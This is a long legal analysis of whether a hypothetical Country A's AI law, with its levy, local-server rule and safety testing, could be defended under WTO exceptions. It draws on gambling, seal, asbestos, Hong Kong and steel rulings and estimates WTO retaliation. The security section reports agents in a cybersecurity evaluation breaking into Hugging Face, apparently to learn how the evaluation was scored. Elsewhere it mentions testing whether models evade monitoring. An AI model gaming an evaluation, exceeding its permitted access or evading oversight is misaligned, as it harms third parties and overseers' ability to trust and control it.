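Article XIV also covers measures that secure compliance with other laws, including those on fraud, privacy and safety. Argentina relied on this ground to defend extra reporting duties and a higher tax on dealings with countries that it classed as uncooperative. The Appellate Body explained that such a measure must help to enforce specific rules in the other law, but need not be certain to succeed. A clause that forbids hospitals to disclose patients' records would be specific enough for Country A to enforce, but a general commitment to trustworthy AI would not.

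The other law must itself be consistent with the GATS, which a panel will presume until the challenger proves otherwise. Still, Country A would be wise to cite its existing privacy law rather than the AI bill, since the Appellate Body warned that one unlawful provision can taint the rest of the same law.

### Whether the government designed the measure for that aim

A respectable aim does not justify a measure that has little to do with it. In *US – Tariff Measures* (2020), the United States defended extra tariffs on Chinese goods as a response to theft and unfair competition, which it called immoral. The panel accepted that norms against such conduct could be public morals. But the United States lost because it did not adequately explain how taxing the particular products it had chosen would protect those norms.

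The later defeat, in January 2026, concerned tax credits for clean energy. Projects could earn a bonus, worth an extra ten percentage points on some credits, if all their structural steel and iron and a rising share of their components were American. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, report that the United States did not contest the breach and relied solely on a public morals defence, arguing that the credits protected Americans from the effects of Chinese forced labour, theft, coercion and unfair competition.

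The panel accepted forced labour and theft as moral concerns, but it found that the United States had not designed the credits to address them. The law did not mention morals, and officials had promoted it as industrial strategy. Projects that used Chinese steel still received the basic credit, while steel from allies that also oppose forced labour did not qualify for the bonus, which made no sense on moral grounds. The defence therefore failed before the panel reached necessity or the chapeau.

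The panel did not exclude every norm with an economic side, but Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, notes that it declined to treat concerns as moral when the government had labelled them economic or security concerns. The panel also held the United States' own conduct against it, because the country was itself using subsidies to pursue dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors. USTR responded to the ruling by promising to "support U.S. jobs and pursue economic and national security", which did not support its moral argument. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. However, Galbraith and Wu pointed out in March that the United States could keep the WTO from adopting the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

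The ruling shows the risk of defending an AI law with arguments the government did not use when passing it. If Country A's finance minister presents the levy as a way to make foreign technology companies pay, the government's lawyers will struggle to present it later as protection against dangerous models. This would be even harder if Country A also subsidised a domestic company to train such a model.

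### Necessity and the alternatives

In the gambling case, the Appellate Body repeated an earlier formula that a "necessary" measure must be much closer to indispensable than to simply making a contribution. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade, and then compares the measure with any alternatives.

The importance of a measure's aim rarely decides the matter, because panels rate most aims highly. The gambling panel ranked the American concerns about as high as protecting people from asbestos. Showing that the measure contributes to its aim takes more evidence. The United States showed a connection between remote gambling and money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by children, but not between remote gambling and organised crime. A government defending an AI law should likewise expect to prove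 each danger separately, because evidence that a model helps hackers does little to show that it helps people make a virus.

The gambling panel nevertheless ruled against the United States because Washington had refused to consult Antigua before acting. The Appellate Body reversed that finding and accepted that the US laws were necessary. Country A may therefore legislate on AI without first negotiating with every country whose companies the law will affect.

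*China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009) had the opposite outcome. China allowed only state-owned companies to import books, films and other works, and had them screen the works for forbidden content. The United States did not dispute China's right to censor, but suggested that the government do the screening itself and let other companies import. China objected to the cost but did not prove that it would be excessive, so it lost. Country A's laboratory rule has a similar weakness, because the need for a test does not show that only a laboratory in Country A can carry it out.

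Brazil had the same trouble defending a programme that gave tax relief to companies making digital television equipment in Brazil. It said the programme would help include poorer people in the digital economy. In *Brazil – Taxation* (2017), the panel accepted that this aim was a matter of public morals, but it did not accept that the discrimination was necessary, since viewers benefit from cheaper equipment wherever it is made.

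An alternative must preserve the level of protection the government has chosen, and it must be practical. The Appellate Body does not count an alternative as reasonably available if it would be prohibitively expensive or technically very difficult. This gives governments considerable freedom, and it is not obvious how that freedom fits with the weighing. If a government may decide how much safety it wants, a panel can hardly rule that the last increment of safety burdens exporters too much. A scholarly comment on the gambling case, *United States*, identifies an apparent contradiction in the necessity test that goes back to a 2000 ruling on Korean beef. Comparing alternatives avoids most of the difficulty, because judges can ask whether another measure would work as well and need not put a value on lives.

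### How exemptions defeat a defence

In the gambling case, the United States passed the necessity test but also had to meet the chapeau, which concerns how a government applies its measure. The United States claimed that it banned remote betting for everyone, American or foreign. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or over the internet. The United States replied that this civil statute could not repeal its criminal laws. The Appellate Body held that, in light of the Act, the United States had not shown that it met the chapeau.

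Antigua's evidence of uneven enforcement was less successful. The panel based its finding on five companies, one foreign and four American. The Appellate Body reversed the finding because a few cases mean little unless one also knows how many suppliers there are, whom the authorities usually prosecute and why they don't prosecute others. Country A should keep records of all three from the day its AI law takes effect.

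In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body accepted that moral concern about the killing of seals made the EU's ban necessary. But the defence failed under the chapeau because the EU had exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts, which can cause the same suffering, and had done more to help Inuit hunters in Greenland use the exemption than those in Canada.

Argentina's rules failed there too. The panel found them necessary for collecting tax, and noted that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the G20 recognised the value of such defensive measures. But Argentina had classed some countries as cooperative merely for opening negotiations on exchanging tax information. The panel rejected the defence, according to 林's *試析阿根廷金融服務案* (2015). Argentina still won the case because the Appellate Body reversed the finding of breach. White & Case's *WTO Appellate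 Body Report* (2016) calls that decision "extremely narrow".

A measure with an exemption can still be defended if the reason for the exemption relates to the danger. The gambling rulings accepted that remote betting raises special concerns and may need different rules from those for casinos. Sparing small AI companies the cost of a safety test is a reason unrelated to the danger, because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

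### When experts disagree about the danger

Protecting human life is clearly one of the listed grounds for an exception, but experts dispute whether advanced AI could cause deaths on a catastrophic scale and how likely that is. The exception for human life sets no minimum probability for a threat, whereas the footnote on public order requires a genuine and serious threat. A government worried about catastrophe would therefore do better to rely on the exception for human life.

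The most useful precedent is *EC – Asbestos* (2001), in which Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos. The Appellate Body held that a government need not quantify a health risk and may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. France could aim to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and it did not have to accept "controlled use", which would leave some risk. This is one of the few cases in which a health defence succeeded in full.

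The asbestos case does not settle the question for AI. Scientists knew that asbestos causes cancer and had death records to prove it, but nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), a dispute over beef, the Appellate Body distinguished a risk that a government can assess from the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove anything absolutely safe. That case arose under a separate agreement on food safety, but a challenger would surely rely on the distinction.

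Suppose experts disagree about the yearly chance that a widely available model helps cause an attack killing 50,000 people in Country A. Some put it at one in a thousand, others at one in a million. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year on the first estimate and one death every twenty years on the second. A panel has no good way to choose between these figures, but it does not have to if there is evidence of how such an attack could happen and what the model would contribute to it.

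That evidence is easier to get for misuse than for a model that escapes its developers' control. Researchers can give two groups of people the same harmless laboratory tasks, chosen to resemble steps in making a weapon, and let only one group use the model. If that group does much better, the danger is no longer speculative. For loss of control, a government would have to rely more on tests in artificial settings, such as whether a model tries to evade monitoring, and on expert testimony about what the results mean outside the laboratory. A panel might accept such evidence under the asbestos ruling, but it would want to know how many serious experts hold the view and why the others reject it.

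Country A should also test models on both sides of its compute threshold, because it has to justify where it set the threshold as well as show that the danger exists. It should collect the risk assessments that developers publish, including the summaries that New York will require from large developers. A foreign government would find it awkward to deny a danger when its own companies publish plans to contain it.

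Governments have some room for precaution, although the GATS has no equivalent of the food safety agreement's clause on provisional measures. That clause allows a government to act when scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as it seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. In *EC – Hormones*, the Appellate Body refused to let a general principle of precaution override the treaty, but it also told panels to remember that responsible governments act cautiously where the harm could be irreversible and deadly. Country A could voluntarily follow the food safety model by requiring a review of its threshold every two years, which would make the rule look less like a permanent barrier based on a guess.

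A less familiar difficulty is showing that the ban contributes to its goal. A model that fails Country A's test can still run in Virginia, and a virus that someone designs with it there could still reach Country A. The more global the danger, the less one country's sales ban reduces it. Country A could answer that the ban keeps the model away from its own hospitals, criminals and officials, and that developers will fix problems to keep their customers. It could also cite the Argentine panel, which counted the combined effect of several measures and their deterrent effect. These arguments are reasonable for misuse inside the country but weaker for an AI that escapes human control elsewhere.

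Panels may defer to governments more than this analysis suggests. They have accepted nearly every aim that governments have put forward, and three trade specialists are unlikely to rule that a parliament's fear of mass death is unfounded. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* advises panels to look at technical evidence but, given their limited expertise, not to redo the government's assessment. It predicts that they will treat voluntary standards and private certification as supplements to regulation rather than alternatives, and that even rules forcing companies to disclose source code and algorithms would probably be allowed.

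This is persuasive about the aim, and probably about how much risk a government may refuse to tolerate. But governments usually lose on other grounds, where it does not help much. The judges accepted the aims of China, Brazil and the EU, but each failed to justify something else about its measure. A panel could accept Country A's claim that AI may kill thousands of people and still ask why domestic companies do not have to take the same precautions.

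### Protecting workers from machines

Unemployment is the hardest problem to fit within the listed exceptions. Tsai-fang Chen, a law professor in Taiwan, argues in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* that it is unclear whether any Article XIV exception would cover a measure against job losses from AI. Governments also have no obvious alternative. They can impose temporary safeguards on goods when a surge of imports injures an industry, but members never agreed on a similar mechanism for services, though the GATS required them to negotiate one.

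Chen wants WTO members to recognise measures that "protect workers from machines", rather than industries from trade, as protecting public morals. This argument has some merit even under the existing rulings. If social inclusion is a moral aim in Brazil, the belief that a society should not discard people willing to work might be one too. Mass unemployment could also threaten public order, though a government would need evidence of more than an ordinary recession.

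The clean energy ruling makes the argument riskier than it was when Chen published it in November 2025. The panel distinguished moral norms from purely economic ones, and a challenger would call employment an economic aim. Country A would need to show that its people regard replacing workers with machines as wrong, not merely costly. Labour laws that already limit automation would be useful evidence, because the panel looked to domestic legislation for what Americans considered immoral.

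Chen's example is a rule that only human agents may deal with call-centre customers, with AI allowed to assist the agents under supervision. If it applied equally to foreign and domestic AI, such a rule could at least be a sincere attempt to protect workers. A levy that exempted domestic AI could not be, since a call-centre worker is no better off for losing her job to domestic AI than to foreign AI.

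A challenger would propose retraining and unemployment benefits instead. These may protect workers' incomes as well as the rule does, but they do not keep people in the jobs, so whether they are true alternatives depends on the rule's aim. Chen considers domestic taxes, welfare and retraining necessary but insufficient. A government that wants to preserve human work for its own sake would have to say so clearly from the beginning and explain why it protects call centres but not translators.

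### Country A's defences

| Part of the bill | What Country A has to justify | Best ground | Alternative a challenger would propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Levy | Thresholds that exempt most domestic revenue | Human life | The same low rate for every supplier |
| (b) Local requirement | Servers and a subsidiary in Country A | Compliance with privacy law | Removal of names, audits and a local representative |
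| (c) Safety condition | A single local laboratory, and a threshold that catches mostly foreign models | Human life | Accredited foreign laboratories and screening of smaller models |

The levy has the weakest defence. It could reduce danger by funding a regulator or discouraging risky conduct, but its design suits neither purpose well. The regulator needs $30 million, which a levy of about 0.55% on all $5.5 billion of AI revenue would raise without any thresholds. At that rate, the foreign developer and its domestic rival would each pay about $820,000. Country A might say that collecting money from very small suppliers is not worth the trouble, which is true of a company with three employees but not of one that earns $150 million from hospitals. Country A would also need some other justification for the $68 million surplus.

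The levy is no better as a deterrent. The foreign developer owes $3 million however safe or dangerous its model is, so the levy gives it no reason to make the model safer. By contrast, the panel believed that Argentina's higher tax discouraged transactions with a high risk of tax evasion, because the tax fell on those transactions. Country A could make a similar argument if it charged only for models above a compute threshold, or cut the rate for models that passed a demanding test, but a threshold based on worldwide revenue doesn't support one.

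Part (b) has a serious purpose. Hospital records are sensitive, and Country A could identify the clause of its privacy law that it wants to enforce. The gambling rulings also support the argument that remote supply can create risks of its own. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* cites several studies indicating that severe limits on data flows generally do little for privacy or security, but concedes that regulators may find it easier to enforce the law against local servers.

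Encryption is only a partial alternative because it protects a record on its way to Virginia and in storage there, but the record normally has to be decrypted before a model can analyse it. A hospital could also remove names and other identifying details before sending the record, and Country A could require audits and a contract that lets its regulator inspect the foreign system. If these measures cost the developer $2 million a year, compared with $13 million for the servers and the subsidiary, Country A would have to show what additional protection the extra $11 million provides.

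The government might answer that foreign police cannot seize a server in its capital, but US authorities might still use the CLOUD Act to obtain data that an American company's subsidiary holds there. The server rule might survive for the few records that hospitals cannot make anonymous, such as complete genomes. The subsidiary requirement probably would not, since a local representative could receive legal papers and answer the regulator's questions.

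Part (c) should be the easiest to defend. Testing can find dangerous abilities before the public has access to them. New York-style disclosure is not an equivalent alternative, because it does not stop a developer from selling a model that fails a test. A panel would probably let Country A require testing before sale if Country A had good evidence that models above the threshold can help people kill.

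A panel would be much less likely to accept the two-year queue, because Country A could cut it to a few months by accrediting foreign laboratories. Unless Country A could prove that supervising those laboratories would be prohibitively expensive, its defence would fail for the same reason China's did in the dispute over its book importers.

Compliance with the chapeau would then depend on how the law treats small domestic models, which it never tests. If one of them could give the same dangerous advice as a large foreign model, a challenger would cite it as evidence of discrimination, as Antigua cited bets on horse races. Country A would need either test results showing that such models are safer or a quick screening test for all of them.

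## Defending a measure on grounds of national security

Country A would struggle to defend parts of its law under the general exceptions because of the necessity test and the chapeau. The security exception in GATS Article XIV *bis* has neither, so a government that qualifies for it may discriminate openly and use a harsher measure than necessary. This gives governments a reason to present safety laws as security laws, but since 2019 WTO panels have limited when a government can do so.

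### The clauses of Article XIV *bis*

*Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) describes the GATS security article as a broad carve-out because "nothing in this Agreement" can prevent the actions it lists.

| Clause | What it provides | An AI example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | A member may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests | Keeping classified tests of a model's hacking ability from a panel |
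| 1(b)(i) | A member may take action it considers necessary for those interests, relating to services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment | Requiring local servers for a model that plans army supplies |
| 1(b)(ii) | The same, relating to fissionable and fusionable materials | Barring a model that explains how to enrich uranium |
| 1(b)(iii) | The same, if taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations | Blocking an enemy state's AI suppliers |
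| 1(c) | A member may carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security | Applying a Security Council embargo to AI services |
| 2 | Members must tell the WTO's services council about measures under 1(b) and 1(c), as fully as possible, and when they end | Notifying the block on the enemy's suppliers |

Most disputes would depend on paragraph 1(b), which sets two conditions. The government must consider its action necessary to protect its essential security interests, and the action must fall within one of the three listed situations. The words "which it considers" let the government judge necessity for itself. If Country A required army contractors to use local servers, it would not have to prove that local servers protect the data better than encryption does. The second condition is stricter because the list is closed and does not include terrorism,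 biological weapons or dangerous technology as such.

GATT Article XXI, the equivalent article for goods, is almost the same (both are reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*), but it also covers traffic in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", whoever buys them. A government could therefore try to argue that a device containing a model built for cyberattacks is an implement of war, but it could not make that argument about the same model rented over a network to civilians, because the corresponding GATS clause covers only services that provision a military.

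Shang and Du suggest in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* that clause 1(c) might justify restricting trade in AI that other states use for repression, since the Charter treats respect for human rights as a condition of peace. But the clause requires an obligation under the Charter, and a general promise to promote human rights is a weak basis for a trade ban that the Security Council has not ordered.

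### The disputes and the test they produced

No panel interpreted the exception for decades, until the WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* did so in 2019. Between 2014 and 2016, after the change of government in Kyiv, Russia banned some goods bound from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic from crossing its territory, and made others detour through Belarus. Russia offered almost no defence on the merits, arguing instead that the panel lost its jurisdiction as soon as Russia invoked security.

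The panel rejected that argument but still ruled for Russia. It accepted that "which it considers" could grammatically be read in several ways. But it reasoned that the three situations exist to limit a government's discretion, and they could not do that if the government alone decided whether they had arisen. It also treated the existence of a war as a matter of fact. The negotiating record supported this reading, because in 1947 an American delegate had warned that an exception for anything related to security would "permit anything under the sun".

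The panel held that an emergency generally means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes count only if they give rise to defence, military or public order interests. Russia's conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified because the UN General Assembly had recognised it as involving armed conflict.

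The panel added a two-part check for good faith. The government must describe its security interest well enough to show that it is genuine, and must explain more when the emergency is less like war. The measure must also be plausible as protection for that interest. It fails this second part only if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the government adopted it for that purpose.

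A measure can fail even this lenient test, as *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) shows. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism. The Qatari broadcaster beIN then could not get Saudi lawyers to sue beoutQ, a service that was pirating its programmes, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute the pirates. The panel applied the same test under the WTO's intellectual property agreement and found that there was an emergency. The extracts in Weiler and colleagues show that it accepted keeping Saudi lawyers away from Qatari clients as a plausible security measure, because the government was trying to end all contact with Qataris. It rejected that defence for the failure to prosecute beoutQ, because a prosecution would not have required contact with any Qatari.

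In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States in four cases, brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, over the extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that it had imposed in 2018 while exempting some countries. The United States relied on a world glut of steel as the emergency in international relations that justified the duties, and submitted statements from the G7 and an OECD meeting that expressed serious concern about excess capacity. The panel that heard China's complaint, in *US – Steel and Aluminium Products* (2022), did not find that this amounted to such an emergency. Governments that rely on international declarations about the dangers of AI are likely to face similar difficulty.

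The fifth case, *US – Origin Marking* (2022), concerned a US rule that goods made in Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The United States had adopted the rule in response to the territory's loss of freedom and autonomy. The panel compared the English, French and Spanish texts of the treaty and concluded that an emergency must be "of the utmost gravity", in effect "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations. It described a scale from friendship to rupture and considered most political tensions too far from rupture to qualify.

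The panel therefore examined how events in Hong Kong had affected relations between governments. It noted that the United States and Hong Kong still had agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services, and that Congress had expressly excluded import restrictions from the sanctions in a 2020 law. It found no emergency, although the European Union, a third party in the case, had seen significant signs of one.

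The two definitions of an emergency differ in ways that matter for AI. The Russian panel's definition includes general instability and requires a defence, military or public order interest. The Hong Kong panel expected an emergency to normally involve military matters but did not require it, and it accepted that the emergency could be in relations between other countries. But it did require a near-breakdown in relations, which seems harder to show than the Russian panel's "heightened tension".

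### Whether each state is its own judge

The United States rejects this line of cases. USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2022) argued that the exception is "self-judging in its entirety", so a panel should only record that a government has invoked it. The United States argues first from the text, reading the words "which it considers" as governing everything that follows, including the list. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, from the steel disputes, adds that the phrase "taken in time of" describes the timing of an action and does not restrict the kind of security interest involved.

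The United States also argues that governments never agreed to let judges review their security decisions, and says it has held this view since the GATT negotiations. When members adopted the panel's report on Russia in April 2019, the US representative made the sharper criticism that the panel had made Russia's case for it because Russia had hardly explained its defence.

That last complaint is fair, but the main argument is weak. If a government could decide for itself that an emergency existed, the list would limit nothing, and the drafters could have stopped after "essential security interests". The European Union replied at the 2019 meeting that unfettered discretion would let governments relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests. The panel also surveyed decades of government statements and found no common understanding supporting either side.

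The United States has a stronger argument about competence. A panel of three trade specialists is poorly placed to judge how close two countries are to a breakdown in relations, and the evidence it can measure may be misleading. For example, two governments can keep delivering each other's parcels while one plants malicious code in the other's power stations.

The rulings have had little practical effect on Washington. The Third World Network reported that Adam Hodge, a US trade official, rejected the steel findings the day they came out, saying the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" members' responses to security threats. *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* (Kobayashi, 2024) notes that the United States appealed the report on China's complaint, and because the Appellate Body is defunct, members never adopted it. Washington also kept the marking rule, and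 Hodge said it would not "cede" its judgment on such matters, according to Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China*. Of these reports, members have adopted only the Russian one.

The disagreement remains unsettled. Members could adopt a binding interpretation of the exception by a three-quarters majority but have not, and the United States restated its position in a December 2025 paper on WTO reform. In 2019, Lester and Zhu proposed a compromise called "rebalancing", under which a government could keep its security measure without a ruling on its motives, while the countries hurt by the measure could withdraw trade benefits of similar value. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* observes that the GATT exception addresses when a member may act but not how, and asks whether rules should also cover the choice of instrument.

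The American position helps Country A. The United States is the foreign government most likely to challenge an AI law, because many of the largest developers are based there. If Country A invoked security, the United States would have trouble asking a panel to reject the defence after insisting for years that no panel may do so. It could instead bring a "non-violation" claim, arguing that the measure, even if lawful, has taken away benefits it reasonably expected. It could also retaliate outside the WTO, regardless of how a panel viewed the defence.

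### Wider clauses in other agreements

Some regional agreements give governments more room:

| Agreement | When a party may act for its essential security | What that could add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 32.2 | Whenever it considers a measure necessary; no list of situations | Almost any measure with a genuine security aim |
| CPTPP, Article 29.2 | The same | The same |
| RCEP (15 Asia-Pacific countries), Article 17.13 | The GATT and GATS situations, plus national emergencies and the protection of critical public infrastructure, whoever owns it | Rules for AI that runs power grids, water or communications |
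| CETA (Canada and the EU), Article 28.6 | A list like the GATT's, but including services and technology for a "military or other security establishment" | AI for intelligence agencies and perhaps the police |

ASEAN's *2nd Protocol to Amend ATIGA* (2025), which updates the South-East Asian agreement on goods, still follows the narrow list in the 1947 GATT. RCEP gives parties the most freedom to require local servers. Its electronic commerce chapter lets a party do so if it considers this necessary for its essential security, and the other parties may not dispute the decision.

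Recent US agreements can also oblige partners to adopt security measures. Under the October 2025 agreement with Malaysia, if the United States restricts imports from a third country on economic or national security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. If Malaysia's measure shut out a third country's AI services, Malaysia might have to defend it at the WTO, and a notification from Washington is not in itself an emergency under the WTO's security exception.

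A broad security exception protects a government only under the agreement that contains it. If Country A and the foreign developer's home country both belonged to the CPTPP, Country A could defend its local-server requirement for hospitals under that agreement by explaining its security interest in good faith. The developer's government could avoid that defence by bringing its case under the GATS, where the closed list applies.

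### Four kinds of AI measure

A requirement that defence users host AI locally fits the security exception best. If an army buys a model for its own use, the rules on government purchasing may already exempt the requirement. The security exception is more useful for private contractors, because it covers services that provision a military "indirectly". The measure must still "relate to" military supply, and the panel in the Russian case read those words as requiring a close and genuine relationship between means and ends. A government could therefore require a shipyard that designs frigates to keep its AI on local servers, but it could not extend the rule to every bank on the ground that some customers are soldiers.

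Excluding suppliers from a rival state is openly discriminatory, which would rule out a defence under the general exceptions but not under the security exception. The difficulty is proving an emergency. India banned TikTok, WeChat and other Chinese apps in June 2020, two weeks after soldiers died in a clash on its border with China, and would have had a good argument if China had brought a case. Australia's ban on the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks did not follow a comparable clash. Shang and Du cite scholars who doubted that the ban was lawful, and the near-breakdown test strengthens those doubts.

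Shang and Du are more optimistic about sanctions on AI. They expected a panel to find the situation in Hong Kong serious enough to count as an emergency, and relied on that to defend a possible European ban on exporting surveillance technology. The panel in the marking case later examined the same situation and found that the United States had not shown an emergency. Shang and Du also thought a serious spying dispute would qualify, but this now looks doubtful unless the dispute had brought relations close to collapse.

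Competition over AI would be harder still to present as an emergency, because it resembles the steel glut. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), a blog post, asks what would have happened if the United States had cited the war in Ukraine instead. A government restricting AI could also cite a war elsewhere, since the marking panel accepted that such a war may count as an emergency. It would then have to show a plausible link between that war and the restricted product, such as a chatbot for hospitals.

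Licensing models with strong hacking ability addresses a real security concern, but it does not clearly fit any of the security exceptions listed in GATS. The licence applies to civilian customers, so it does not concern military supply. The exception for war and other emergencies covers action taken during the emergency, whereas a government adopts a licensing law beforehand. The nuclear clause might protect a test of whether a model helps people enrich uranium, but not tests for cyberattacks or viruses. In peacetime, the government would have to defend those tests as protection for human life or public order.

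A government may not be able to use the GATT's security exception to defend a rule on a robot that contains such a model if the rule is challenged under the TBT Agreement. Hong Kong argued that the exception does not apply to TBT claims, and the panel left the question open by not ruling on those claims. The government could still cite Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, which lists national security among the legitimate aims of a product rule, but a panel, not the government, would then decide whether the rule was necessary.

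A general safety levy has the weakest claim to the security exception. It applies to sales to hospitals, shops and households, and spending the proceeds on the army would not turn those sales into military supply. As an example of bad faith, the panel in the Russia case described a government relabeling its trade interests as security interests, and a levy that mostly spares domestic companies would invite that accusation. In a real war, however, a charge on the enemy's suppliers would almost certainly pass, because the plausibility check is so lenient.

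### Could AI agents cause an emergency?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The panel in the marking case stressed that the emergency must be "in" international relations, so the incident does not qualify merely because it was an emergency for Hugging Face. One American company's software attacked another American company, and no two governments came close to breaking off relations.

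A different intrusion could qualify as an emergency. Suppose agents from a laboratory in a foreign country shut down Country A's electricity grid, and the foreign government refused to stop them or hand over evidence. If Country A expelled that country's diplomats and closed the border, a panel would probably find an emergency, even if the agents had acted by accident. The panel would look at how far relations had deteriorated and would not have to decide who was to blame.

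Under the marking panel's definition, an AI accident that killed thousands of people might not count as an emergency if every government cooperated in response, because relations between states would be excellent. A much smaller intrusion could count if it ended in a diplomatic rupture. Country A would do better after such an accident under the Russian panel's definition, since widespread blackouts and disorder could amount to "general instability engulfing" a state. The marking panel did not follow that wording, so a future panel would have to choose between the two definitions.

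Even then, Country A would have to connect its measure with the danger. The connection is plausible if it cuts off the laboratory whose agents caused the blackout. It is much less plausible if it requires every foreign developer to open a subsidiary, because a subsidiary does not stop an agent from attacking a grid. Saudi Arabia's security defence of its failure to prosecute beoutQ was rejected because it lacked such a connection.

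### What the exception could cover in Country A

Country A is at peace, so it can rely only on the clauses about military supply and nuclear materials. Suppose, of the $900 million in private hospital and bank purchases exposed to challenge under part (b), $30 million is spent by a hospital that treats soldiers under contract and a bank that runs the army's payroll. The exception could cover a requirement limited to that military work, but applying the requirement to the other $870 million, about 97% of the total, would need another defence.

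Now suppose that relations with Country D collapse after a border clash, and that D's suppliers earn $300 million a year from AI in Country A:

| Part of the bill | In peacetime | During the emergency with Country D |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Levy | Not covered | A special charge on D's suppliers |
| (b) Local requirement | AI for the armed forces and their contractors | Rules that keep sensitive data out of D's reach |
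| (c) Safety condition | Models supplied to the armed forces; perhaps the nuclear part of the test | Stricter tests for D's models, or a ban on them |

Country A could shut D's suppliers out of its market, but they account for only 6% of foreign AI revenue. The developer that serves Country A's hospitals comes from a different country, which has normal relations with Country A. Country A could argue that the developer's servers must also be safe from D's hackers, but it would have to explain why servers in Virginia are more exposed than local ones. It would be even harder to explain how the $3 million levy on the developer protects anyone from Country D.

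## Estimating the response: WTO cases and US retaliation against digital services taxes

Country A's defences have gaps, so its government has to estimate how other countries would respond to the law. They could bring a WTO case. Judges would decide whether the law breaks the rules, and arbitrators might later decide how much trade was lost because of it. The United States could also skip the WTO and put tariffs on Country A's goods under American law, as it has threatened to do over digital services taxes (DSTs) since 2019. Careful drafting would help Country A a great deal in a WTO case but less against American tariffs, which depend more on how much tax American companies pay and how much Country A sells to the United States.

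### How long a WTO case takes

WTO rules set a time limit for almost every stage of a dispute, but most disputes take longer. Antigua's case against the US gambling laws is one of the few services disputes to reach the retaliation stage.

| Stage | Time the rules allow | *US – Gambling* |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days, after which the complainant may ask for a panel | Antigua asked for talks in March 2003 |
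| Panel | Six months, or nine at most | July 2003 to November 2004 |
| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | January to April 2005 |
| Time to comply | Usually no more than 15 months | Until April 2006 |
| Second panel, if the two sides disagree about compliance | 90 days | Ruled against the United States in March 2007 |
| Arbitration on the amount of retaliation | 60 days | Decision in December 2007 |

Antigua waited four years and nine months for the WTO to set the amount of retaliation it would allow. If a case against Country A took as long, and Country A kept collecting $98 million a year, it would collect about $465 million before anyone could retaliate with the WTO's permission. It would normally not have to refund any of that money.

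### What Antigua won

Antigua told the arbitrators that the US laws cost it $3.4 billion a year. The United States put the loss at $500,000. The arbitrators settled on $21 million.

The gap came mostly from different assumptions about how the United States would have complied with the ruling. Antigua assumed that Americans would have been free to place every kind of bet with its casinos. But the United States had lost under the chapeau because of its law on horse racing, and two of the three arbitrators accepted that it could have complied by opening only remote betting on horses, a far smaller market.

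Antigua also had trouble finding a way to retaliate. The country has about 100,000 people and imports much of what it uses from the United States, so higher tariffs would have hurt its own consumers and hardly affected American exporters. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend its obligations on American intellectual property, up to the same $21 million a year. It could, for example, have allowed local companies to sell American films without paying the studios. WTO members gave final permission in January 2013, and Antigua threatened for years to use it but did not. The United States, meanwhile, had started the procedure for withdrawing its gambling commitment and agreed on compensation with the European Union and several other members.

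The same method would probably produce a modest figure for Country A's levy. Suppose that exempt domestic companies take $20 million of sales a year from foreign suppliers because they don't pay the levy. Arbitrators would compare this with a lawful version, such as a 2% levy on everyone. Foreign suppliers would then pay $4 million more in levy but win back the $20 million of sales. The authorised retaliation would be about $20 million a year, although foreign suppliers pay $96 million in levy. Country A's laboratory queue is a bigger liability, since the last developer in line would lose $300 million of sales over two years.

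### Appeals that nobody can hear

A government that loses before a panel can now avoid even this by appealing. WTO members may not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, as Cipollini explains, and the Appellate Body's last member finished their term on 30 November 2020, so an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and the United States did it after losing the steel case that China brought. Until members adopt a report, the losing government has no deadline for compliance and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

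Some members have agreed not to do this to one another. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), set up in 2020, three arbitrators hear the appeal and their award binds both sides without a vote. Participants include the European Union, China, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Japan and Mexico, and Britain and Malaysia joined in 2025. The United States and India have not joined. Participants have rarely used the arrangement. Its first award came in December 2022, in the EU's complaint about Colombian duties on frozen chips.

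Whether Country A could block a ruling would depend on which country complained. If Country A belonged to the MPIA and China complained on behalf of its own AI developers, the case would end in a binding award. If the United States complained, Country A could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

### The case Washington never brought

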